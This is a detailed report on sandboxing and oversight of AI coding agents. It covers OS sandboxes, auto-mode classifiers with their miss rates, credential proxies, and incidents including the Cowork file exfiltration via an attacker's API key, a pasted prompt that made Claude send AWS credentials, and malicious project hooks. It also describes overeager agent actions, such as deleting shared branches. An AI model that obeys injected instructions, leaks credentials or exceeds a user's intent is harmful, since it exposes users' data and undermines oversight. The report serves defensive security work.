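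Commands have no direct route to the network. On Linux, each runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox, and it refuses requests to any host whose name is not on an allowlist.

The Janus design left open how to make an uncooperative program use a proxy. Claude Code, like Janus, passes its proxy settings to programs through environment variables, but it blocks all network connections from programs that ignore them. This also breaks most database drivers and some other legitimate tools.

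The allowlist starts empty. When a command first needs a new host and the user is approving actions personally, Claude Code prompts the user, who can allow the host for that session or permanently. The proxy normally does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot distinguish a harmless upload from one that contains a stolen key. It also relies on the host name the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that a hostile program may be able to exploit this to reach hosts not on the list.

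Seccomp has only a small, optional role in the Linux version. It blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. Some of those programs have broad privileges, so a command that can reach Docker's socket, for example, effectively has access to the whole host.

The process outside the sandbox controls whether a command runs inside it. If the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may request to run it again without the sandbox. In Manual mode the user decides, but if the user has already written a rule approving the command, that rule also approves the retry without a prompt. Users and administrators can forbid such retries. Anthropic acknowledges that, by default, a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can lead the outer process to run a command unconfined.

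Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. User-configured hooks run with the user's full access, as do local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other tools and services through the Model Context Protocol. To confine all of this, a user has to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

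With the sandbox on, the agent with the failing test can edit the source and rerun the test without asking for permission. The test can read the cloud credentials file unless the developer has blocked access to it, but the test cannot connect to an unapproved host. Opening the pull request is harder. On a Mac, Git cannot use SSH, a common way of logging in to a code host, from inside the sandbox. The developer can switch to HTTPS or exempt Git's network commands from the sandbox, which lets them reach any host. Even with HTTPS, the developer has to allow the code host, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak.

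Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, so developers could give each remaining prompt more attention. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, but outsiders can inspect how it confines agents because Anthropic published its code.

### Codex and Claude Cowork

Codex uses similar mechanisms with different defaults. According to OpenAI's documentation, the sandbox is on by default when Codex runs on the user's computer. Commands can write to the workspace (the current directory and temporary directories) but have no network access. Codex asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. OpenAI's September 2026 guidance still recommends this "Ask for approval" mode for most tasks.

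On macOS, Codex also uses Seatbelt. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes its earlier method on Linux, which used Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to block network calls. Codex now uses bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. A seccomp filter cannot inspect the data a program sends, but it can block network calls entirely, which is enough to enforce a default of no network access.

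Inside the workspace, Codex also gives the agent read-only access to the `.git` directory, where Git keeps a project's history, and to directories that hold Codex's own configuration. A commit writes to `.git`, so an agent that has fixed the test should need approval to commit the fix. For web searches, Codex by default uses an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to text that an attacker has just planted, but OpenAI still tells users to distrust the results.

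The users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, may never have typed a shell command. Anthropic decided that it could not expect them to judge one, so it put the agent in a full virtual machine. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the host: the one the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user can share a folder as read-only, or allow reading and writing with or without deletion.

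In the first version of Cowork, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent out, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs. The company says this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still limits that code's access to files and the network. Local MCP servers moved out as well, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the host. Companies also disliked that the isolation kept their security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

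| | Claude Code | Codex | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp | Virtual machine |
| Where commands can write | Working and temporary directories, once the sandbox is on | Workspace, except protected directories | Folders shared for writing |
| Network access for commands | Approved hosts only, once the sandbox is on | None | Hosts on an allowlist |
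| Who normally decides on exceptions | A classifier | The user | The user or an administrator, in advance |

### A classifier in place of the user

The classifier in the table is a second model that decides whether an action may go ahead, an arrangement Anthropic calls auto mode. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and Anthropic has since extended it to interactive sessions on nearly every kind of account. A developer who installs Claude Code and changes no settings therefore usually starts with a classifier and no operating-system sandbox. With Codex, the same developer starts with a sandbox and answers the prompts personally.

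OpenAI offers a similar reviewer, Auto-review, but users have to turn it on. OpenAI describes it as a separate agent that grades requests to leave the sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox get no extra review. OpenAI argues that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission. For its own internal use, OpenAI requires Codex to run in the sandbox, with Auto-review on and a managed list of network destinations.

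Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it tries to help but goes further than the user wanted, makes an honest mistake, follows an injected instruction, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for the first two, because it had examples of them from its own staff's use of Claude. In one example of what Anthropic calls overeager actions, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop.

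Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except those broad enough to allow any code. It then approves most actions that only read and most edits inside the project. The classifier judges the rest, such as shell commands that change something, from the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, so that instructions in a stranger's bug report, for example, cannot reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like an attack.

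The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. The second reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged and clears many of the false alarms. Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
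| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage thus spares users many interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

A miss rate of 17% matters more over a long session. If misses were independent, the classifier would catch all of ten overeager actions with probability 0.83^10, or about 0.16, so the chance that at least one got through would be about 84%. (The match with the fall in prompts is a coincidence.) However, an agent may take thousands of harmless actions before it attempts ten overeager ones.

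Misses are unlikely to be independent. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. It may make the same mistake repeatedly in a session with such an ambiguous remark and none in another. If the classifier either caught all ten actions or missed all ten, the chance of at least one miss would be only 17%, but a miss would let all ten through. The average is 1.7 misses whether or not they are independent.

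When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. This limit stops the agent from trying variations forever, but it doesn't help when the classifier approves a dangerous action the first time.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched prompts off, and arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully. Based on the later experiment, few people seem to review that carefully. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the 1,053 testers. Those commands were clearly dangerous, though, and an overeager action often looks like reasonable work.

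Tests with deliberate attacks gave mixed evidence about the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without the classifier, so nearly all the resistance came from the models. The attacks were also tuned against an older Claude model, and tuning them against a current one might make them more effective.

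Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user can run auto mode and the sandbox together to cover different failures. The classifier may block a harmful action that the sandbox would permit, such as deleting work in the project directory. The sandbox limits what a command can do if the classifier wrongly approves it, as long as the command runs inside the sandbox.

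### How many people run a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) gives one of the few published counts of how many people confine their agents. Prasakis, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was building a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs and surveyed people to find out what put them off existing ones. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Among those, 26 (38.2%) were using an isolation environment, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

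Lack of interest was a bigger obstacle than difficulty. Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too hard (respondents could choose several reasons). Among the 33 current and former users, the separation that makes a sandbox useful also led to complaints. Eight complained about having to set up their tools and logins again inside the sandbox, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host.

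SideKernel tries to remove some of this friction by automatically making the current directory available in the microVM and copying over the user's Claude Code configuration. Its threat model assumes a hostile agent, whatever the cause, and covers both harm to the host and theft of data inside the sandbox. Prasakis compared it with four other local microVM sandboxes on 23 tests of convenience. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. Prasakis designed the tests and built one of the sandboxes tested, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

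The survey is weak evidence of how many users in general run a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents from a professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and fellow students, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the real rate to be well below 38.2%. But the count may leave out people who rely on their agent's built-in sandbox. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used an isolation environment said one reason was that the built-in sandbox was enough. Counting them would raise the share to 33 of 68, or about 49%. Even that figure could miss Codex users who do not know their sandbox is on by default.

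## Losses that needed no escape, 2025 to 2026

A sandbox can work as designed and still leave its user exposed. Between late 2025 and May 2026, security researchers and vendors described four ways an agent could give away a user's data or credentials, or run a stranger's commands, without anyone breaking through a kernel or a virtual machine. The cases come from demonstrations, bug reports and one planned exercise, and none of the accounts names a user who lost data to a real attacker.

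### Sandboxes that left credentials readable

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gained a sandbox on macOS with version 2.0 in late 2025. Its developers had noticed that users' lists of pre-approved commands often gave the agent more power than anyone wanted. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a command in the sandbox could write only to the open project and a temporary directory, and had no network access unless the user allowed it. It could read the rest of the disk, except for files the user had told Cursor to ignore.

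These limits protect the user's files from damage but do less to protect a password or key, which a thief only has to read. Blocking the network does not fully prevent theft, because a command's output goes back to the agent, which passes it to a language model that usually runs on another company's servers. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, therefore assume that an attacker may be able to extract anything a command prints.

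Other vendors made the same choice. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly everything by default, and Zed, another code editor, lets them read most of the disk. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a list of readable files that is empty by default, and an empty list permits everything. In November 2025 a Codex user, thomas34298, made a similar complaint on the forum Hacker News in *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval*. The user wrote that the model would usually decline a direct request for a private key, but nothing in the sandbox would stop it from reading one. The user had understood from OpenAI's documentation that Codex needed approval to work outside the project. The user also said that Codex's developers closed such reports and suggested running Codex in a container or a virtual machine.

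Confinement failed in these cases because it relied on valuable data being outside the sandbox. A credentials file that a confined command can read is effectively inside, even if it is stored far from the project. Vendors probably allow such reads by default because builds and tests load compilers, libraries and settings from many places, and nobody knows the full list beforehand.

Criminals have already used agents to find credentials. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series from Docker, which sells sandboxes, describes a malicious package that looked for an AI agent already installed and signed in on the developer's computer and used it to search for secrets. The package started the agent with its permission checks off, so this was not a sandbox failure, but it shows why an attacker would value an agent that can read everything.

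Cursor and Anthropic have since added settings that close the gap, but neither has changed its default. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes a "workspace" boundary, under which the agent asks before reading files outside the project. In the directory that holds the user's SSH keys, confined commands can then read only the list of servers the user has connected to. Under the default boundary, they can read the whole directory. Claude Code lets users name credential files that commands may not read and environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) to remove before commands run. A broader setting blocks commands from reading the home directory and other places that hold user files, apart from the project and a few exceptions.

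OpenAI let users write more detailed rules. Its *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that set each path to read, write or deny. A profile can restrict commands to the project and the few system files that common tools need, and block all files of a given type within the project. More specific rules override general ones, and deny takes precedence when two rules are equally specific.

Users can easily get such rules wrong. Reehals (2026) points out in *Claude Code sandbox*, a developer's guide, that a user who blocks the home directory and then reopens the project directory also reopens any secrets stored in the project. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands does not hide it from Claude's own file-reading tool. A permission rule that denies the tool access also applies to sandboxed commands, so the tool can still read the file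 when a user sets only the sandbox rule.

The developer with the failing test can hide the cloud credentials from the agent, because the test doesn't need them. Hiding the login for the code host is harder, because the agent needs it to open the pull request. The agent can do this without seeing the login only if a credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox, adds the login to the agent's requests.

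### Settings that took effect before consent

A project downloaded from a stranger often includes settings for programming tools. In Claude Code, a project's settings can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session, and can list MCP servers to start. Because a stranger may have written them, Claude Code prompts the developer to confirm that they trust the folder.

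Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before the developer had answered the prompt asking whether to trust the project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook from them before the prompt appeared. Just opening Claude Code to review a malicious pull request would therefore have run the attacker's commands.

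Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) described flaws of this kind for the security company Check Point in *Caught in the Hook*. Besides the problem with hooks, they found that a project's settings could override the request for approval before an MCP server started. Another setting could redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the developer's Anthropic API key, to an attacker's server. Check Point notes that API keys in the same Anthropic workspace share files stored in the cloud, so a thief with one key might read, change or delete a whole team's files and run up charges.

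None of this required a language model to make a mistake. Claude Code's sandbox would not have helped, because hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. The sandbox's designers assumed that a workload could not influence the policy that confines it, but here both came in the same download.

Anthropic fixed the flaws before Check Point published them in February 2026. Claude Code now asks the developer and waits for an answer before it acts on project settings, starts external tools or contacts Anthropic's servers. Anthropic advises other agent developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though both happen on the user's own machine.

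The trust check failed again within months. According to *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a malicious project could pass for part of a folder the developer had already trusted, and its hooks would then run immediately. The attacker had to know or guess where such a folder was. The flaw affected Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83.

Until version 2.1.285, Claude Code let a trusted project's settings restore retries outside the sandbox after the user had forbidden them. A developer who trusts a project enough to work on it has not necessarily agreed to let it loosen the sandbox. Claude Code now keeps the user's prohibition in place. Where an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores project settings that would weaken it.

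### A prompt the user pasted

In February 2026 Anthropic tested its own staff with a fake attack. A researcher emailed an employee to ask for help with a task, and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions but included a request to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

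The result comes from one prompt, so it is not a general failure rate. Still, it differs sharply from Claude's record against instructions hidden in the material it reads. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The rate rose to 5% or 6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

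Much of that resistance depends on detecting a difference between what the user wants and the instructions in the injected text. The exercise had no such difference, because the instruction came from the user. The classifier in auto mode has the same difficulty, because the user's own messages authorized the action. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. A careful contractor might have asked why a setup task needed to send credentials anywhere, but a company could not rely on every contractor to ask.

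The agent could reach the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud and send them out without escaping the sandbox, contrary to the assumption that anything worth protecting lies outside it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in this situation: a network rule that blocks the upload regardless of intent, and a file rule that keeps the credentials away from the agent.

Anthropic does not report whether the employee had Claude Code's sandbox switched on. The sandbox's default settings would have given only partial protection, since the agent's commands could still have read the credentials file. If a command had tried to reach an address not on the allowed list, Claude Code would have asked the employee to approve it, and the employee already trusted the instructions. In auto mode, the request would have gone to the classifier, which relies on the employee's words.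 The network limit is dependable here only if neither the employee nor the classifier can add an address during the task. Claude Code now has a strict setting that refuses every address not already on the list, and administrators can impose their own list.

The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. When the team shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read messages there. The team added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

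### An approved address and someone else's account

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, with its virtual machine and list of approved addresses, as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a document with hidden instructions could make the agent send the user's files to an attacker without the user approving anything. The demonstration used a folder of confidential property records that included partial social security numbers.

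The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor describes as more resistant to injection, leaked customer records through the same flaw.

The attack did not break out of the virtual machine. The attacker could obtain only files from the shared folder, and the user's credentials stayed on the host, where the agent could not reach them. The attacker didn't need those credentials to upload the files, because the hidden instructions supplied a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Cowork's proxy allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic's own service, and did not check whose account would receive the files.

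In Hardy's story, the compiler at Tymshare used its own authority on behalf of an outsider. Cowork's agent did almost the reverse, using an outsider's authority on the user's data. The loss is closer to the leak that Lampson worried about, through a channel the program is supposed to use. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly", yet the data left, so the assumption that harm requires crossing the boundary failed. Such a leak is hard to find afterward because the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

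Anthropic presents the case as a risk it missed. PromptArmor calls the flaw known but unresolved, because the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in claude.ai before Cowork existed and Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the flaw. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025, though it places the flaw in Claude Code. In both of these accounts, Anthropic knew of the flaw when it released Cowork. Anthropic's warning told users to watch for suspicious actions, and PromptArmor quotes the developer Simon Willison's objection that it is unfair to expect this of people who do not program.

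Those users had reason to think the network limits would protect them. Willison (2026) observes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list of approved addresses was there partly to stop injected instructions from sending data out.

Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now prefers to think of each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address lets the agent use every function there. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's service to work, but the same address also accepted file uploads to any Anthropic account. The Tymshare compiler's license was too broad in the same way.

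Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts and can read traffic to Anthropic's service. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

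The fix is precise because Anthropic runs both the agent and the service, and knows which token each session should use. Other addresses are harder. Reehals describes github.com as a platform of user-controlled content rather than a single destination, and recommends allowing narrower addresses such as GitHub's API. That helps, but by Anthropic's reasoning it still grants every function the API offers. To distinguish between those functions, a proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and understand GitHub's requests. Claude Code's proxy does neither by default. An experimental setting lets it decrypt traffic to insert credentials, but does not filter the content.

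The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and page fetching bypass its network limits, and recommends turning search off unless the user needs it.

Lists of approved commands can fail in a similar way. Cohen and Fogel cite a flaw in Cursor, published in January 2026, that let an earlier step change the conditions under which an approved command ran, turning a harmless command into an attack. Cursor checked each command against the list separately, just as Cowork's proxy checked only the address.

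### Pillar Security's comparison of 14 sandboxes

Cohen and Fogel wrote for Pillar Security, a company that sells security software for AI. They analyzed 14 sandboxes for coding agents and sorted them into four tiers by technology.

| Tier | Examples | Weakness that Cohen and Fogel name |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Daytona | A kernel exploit breaks the boundary |
| A kernel in user space | Modal, which uses gVisor | Security depends on gVisor's own correctness |
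| MicroVMs | E2B, which uses Firecracker; Docker Sandboxes | Session limits, slower starts, memory overhead |
| Restrictions by the user's operating system | nono, Bubblewrap | Unsuitable for services with many tenants |

The last two rows are mainly practical drawbacks, although they are labelled failure modes. The first two concern the strength of the barrier between the sandbox and the host, and that barrier was not at fault in any of the four cases above.

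The comparison is more useful for the two questions Cohen and Fogel tell buyers to ask. The first is what they are isolating the computer from, such as a stranger's code, a package's installation script, or injected instructions. For injected instructions, Cohen and Fogel recommend cutting off the network and restricting what the agent can read, rather than a particular isolation tier. The second is what buyers are putting inside the sandbox. In Cohen and Fogel's view, a microVM that contains AWS credentials is not meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials.

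That claim is right about the danger of the agent giving the credentials away, but it is too strong as a general statement, because a microVM still protects the rest of the host better if an attacker exploits a kernel bug. The comparison's details on individual products also need checking. It lists Claude Code as able to read only the current project and as having no reported flaws, but Anthropic documents much broader access, and Donenfeld and Vanunu published their findings on the same day as the comparison.

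Pillar later widened its definition of the danger, arguing in July 2026 that an agent's blast radius includes every file the agent can write that the host later trusts, according to TNW's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

### Is isolation aimed at the wrong problem?

Some critics conclude from cases like these that the industry chose the wrong defense. *Sandboxes Are Not Security* traces agents' sandboxes to services such as Jupyter and Repl.it, which ran strangers' code and had to protect their own machines from it. Sandboxes made sense there because the code itself was the threat. According to this account, companies that sold sandboxes then offered them to builders of agents, who adopted them although the threat had changed.

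Cohen and Fogel make the narrower criticism that a sandbox protects the host from what is inside it but "doesn't protect the sandbox from itself". They still recommend sandboxes, but as the last layer of defense rather than the first.

Lasso, a company that sells AI security products, demonstrated two attacks in tests of NemoClaw, Nvidia's environment for running the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox. The attacks exploited the way agents handle outside data and software packages. The newsletter bdtechtalks concludes from these tests that sandboxes do not stop such agents from leaking data and that security needs rethinking from first principles.

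Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that containers and microVMs suit agents poorly because they need extra privileges, prepared system images and time to start. People sometimes confuse this complaint about overhead with the one about purpose. Wang and Zheng propose a lighter sandbox built from ordinary Linux features, so they accept that isolation is worth having. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which has an interest in that sandbox.

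Pillar and Lasso have an interest too, since both sell products that watch or test agents, and a customer who thought a sandbox was enough would have less reason to buy them. Their interest doesn't make the criticism wrong. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, because it sells agents and wants customers to believe it can contain them, yet it reported two of the most damaging examples itself.

The first of two replies to the critics is that several of the failures were errors in configuration or in the software around the sandbox. Anthropic says the virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed in Cowork was a proxy it had written itself. Docker counted at least ten public incidents with six AI coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026, and attributes them to agents acting with insufficient boundaries. Docker would profit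 from that diagnosis, but the diagnosis fits the many users who run no sandbox.

In the pasted-prompt case, the model followed an instruction the user had given, so a classifier checking for the user's intent would have found it. Limits on file and network access were the only defense left. Better judgment about what the agent was doing would not have been a good substitute for isolation in this case.

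The reply is convincing for the pasted prompt because the employee's setup task needed neither the credentials nor the attacker's address, so a fixed rule could have blocked access to both without anyone recognizing the attack. The same reasoning applies to most of the credentials that agents can read by default. But "configuration error" is a harsh term for that default access when several vendors shipped the same open setting and left users to discover it.

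Isolation would mostly not have fixed the problem with project settings, and Anthropic had to change the order in which Claude Code started up. A container or virtual machine around the whole program would have limited what a malicious hook could reach, but the API key would normally have been inside with the hook.

The reply does not fully account for the Cowork case, because the user had configured nothing wrongly and limits on both files and the network were in force. Those limits protected the rest of the computer but could not protect the folder the user had shared. Anthropic stopped the leak with a rule about whose account a request was for. A proxy at the edge of a sandbox can enforce such a rule, so the critics overstate their case if they mean that nothing at the boundary can help. But a stronger kernel or a better virtual machine would not have provided the rule, and somebody has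 to write one for each service an agent uses.

Even well-written sandbox rules cannot block an action that the task requires. The developer with the failing test can hide the cloud credentials, block unknown addresses and limit pull requests to one project. But if a stranger's bug report leads the agent to put the wrong thing in a pull request to that project, the sandbox has no basis for stopping it.

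## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox, 2025 to 2026

To open a pull request, an agent needs the developer's credential for the code host. If an injected instruction makes the agent leak that credential, every system that accepts it may need investigation, as *AI Agent Governance*, a guide by Roy and Narang that Docker published in November 2026, points out. A security team has to work out what left the machine, replace the credential and check whether anyone used it.

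A credential proxy avoids this by letting the agent use a login that it never holds.

### How a credential proxy works

When the agent is ready to open the pull request, it runs a command inside the sandbox that prepares a request to the code host, with no credential in it. The sandbox can connect only to the proxy, which runs outside it. The proxy refuses the request if the destination is not on an allowlist. Otherwise it takes the developer's token from its own store, adds it to the request's authorization header (the line that identifies the sender) and forwards the request. The code host treats this like any other request from the developer, and its reply goes back through the proxy to the agent.

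Git and similar programs expect to find a credential. Many designs let them run unchanged by giving them a placeholder, a meaningless string that the proxy swaps for the real key.

Anthropic recommends a credential proxy to companies that run agents. The proxy keeps all the keys in one place instead of giving each agent a copy, and it can log every request. Programs must not be able to bypass it, so an operator may need firewall rules that redirect all traffic to the proxy, or a microVM with no network card and only a direct channel to the host.

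The proxy also needs protection from the agent. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, offers a proxy that runs on the same computer as the agent, so an operating-system sandbox has to stop the agent from reading the proxy's files, the user's keyring and other credential files. Isolation is well suited to this job because the makers of containers and microVMs assumed that anything worth stealing would be outside the sandbox, and the proxy puts the key there.

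In the setups Anthropic describes, the whole agent runs inside the sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that keep the agent outside and send only its commands into a sandbox. A proxy adds API keys, which the agent cannot see, to requests for hosts the user has chosen. Willison preferred this arrangement because an agent inside its own sandbox can alter itself or its surroundings, and because a separate sandbox is easier to audit. Willison also had smaller, cheaper models in mind, since they make more mistakes and follow injected instructions more readily. Users of the coding agent Pi have to turn off its built-in tools, which would otherwise act directly on their computer.

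### Adding a key to encrypted traffic

Code hosts and many other services use HTTPS, which encrypts each request from the program to the server. An ordinary proxy between them can see which host the program is connecting to, but it cannot read or change the request. The key goes in an encrypted header, so the proxy cannot add it.

Requests to the language model are easier to handle. Claude Code lets users change the address it sends these requests to, so a user can have it send them unencrypted to a proxy on the same computer. The proxy adds the API key and encrypts each request before sending it on. This setting doesn't affect Git's requests.

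A more general solution is a proxy that decrypts traffic. Programs recognize a server by its certificate, which a certificate authority has signed, and each system keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. The operator creates a private authority for the proxy and adds it to the list inside the sandbox. When a program connects to the code host, the proxy answers with a certificate in the code host's name, signed by the private authority. The program accepts the certificate and sends the proxy an encrypted request. The proxy decrypts the request, adds the credential, encrypts it again and sends it to the real server.

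Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product for agents, works this way, according to *Docker Sandboxes (sbx) vs Sandcat* (Warski, 2026). The method works with any web service, but someone has to manage the certificates, and programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working. The proxy can also read everything it decrypts, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers.

The alternative is to leave the encryption intact and have a tool outside the sandbox make the request. In Anthropic's example, the agent sends Git commands to an MCP server, which passes them to a Git proxy on the host machine, and the proxy adds the login and contacts the code-hosting service. Somebody has to write or install such a tool for each service, but the tool can allow fewer actions than the login does. If it can only open pull requests, an injected instruction cannot use it to delete a project.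 The tool still uses the developer's authority at the request of an agent that a stranger may have misled, so its author has to avoid the mistake in Hardy's compiler.

### How current tools handle secrets

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security company Kudelski, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell. All four can keep at least one real key from the agent. Nono, which uses Landlock on Linux, gives each tool call its own limited authority and a "phantom" key, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026). Docker Sandboxes uses its decrypting proxy, and microsandbox's listed features include placeholder substitution.

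NVIDIA's OpenShell treats the key for the language model differently from other credentials. According to NVIDIA, when the agent calls a model, a router outside the sandbox removes any key the agent supplied and adds the real one. A proxy that did this for file uploads would also have stopped the attack on Claude Cowork, because the files would have gone to the user's own account.

For other services, the user attaches credentials when creating the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces least-privilege credential scoping*, OpenShell injects only those credentials and purges them when it deletes the sandbox. A developer could attach the login for the code host but not the cloud key. But if OpenShell injects a credential in usable form, code in the sandbox can read it while the sandbox exists, and only the network rules can prevent that code from sending it elsewhere.

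A table in *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) lists microsandbox and OpenShell among products that, as typically deployed, do not keep keys out of the sandbox. The makers' descriptions contradict this, at least for users who turn on the relevant features.

These proxies don't protect keys that are already in the files the agent works on. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose database passwords, registry tokens and private keys, and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a September 2026 test on a fake app with a settings file full of API keys. TNG tried six kinds of attack on four sandboxes, two of which it had built. None blocked every attack, though TNG considered each sandbox better than none.

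A key in a project folder can also leak without an attacker. Roy and Narang report that a researcher known as Cereblab intercepted traffic from the coding agent Grok Build in 2026 and found it uploading whole repositories in the background. In one test on a 12 GB repository, the agent had uploaded about 5.1 GiB when Cereblab stopped recording. The traffic included fake secrets that Cereblab had planted and, in a follow-up test, files that Cereblab had told the agent not to read. The instruction didn't prevent the upload because a part of the program other than the model performed it. Whole-repository uploads stopped on July 13, after a change on the provider's servers.

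### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's own system, Tracekit Box, is a useful example because the paper documents both its proxy and the proxy's flaws. Ghosh released it as open source in October 2026. The typical job in the paper is to fix a failing test, upgrade a dependency and open a pull request.

Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The microVM can exchange data only with a proxy on the host, which also handles DNS lookups. If the agent tries to reach a server that is not on the allowlist, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. The proxy always blocks the address from which cloud machines obtain their own credentials, even if it is on the allowlist.

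The user binds each secret to exact host names and to one header. Inside the microVM, the agent finds a placeholder that ends in 32 hexadecimal digits. If a request to the right host has the placeholder in the right header, the proxy swaps in the real key. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. It also searches replies for the real key and blanks it out, in case a server repeats it.

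Ghosh limited the damage the proxy's private certificate authority could do by making it valid only for hosts that have a secret. By default the proxy does not decrypt other HTTPS connections. A placeholder could leak through one of those connections, but it would be useless to the recipient. Before the microVM starts, the software leaves out common credential files and refuses to continue if any project file contains one of the user's secrets.

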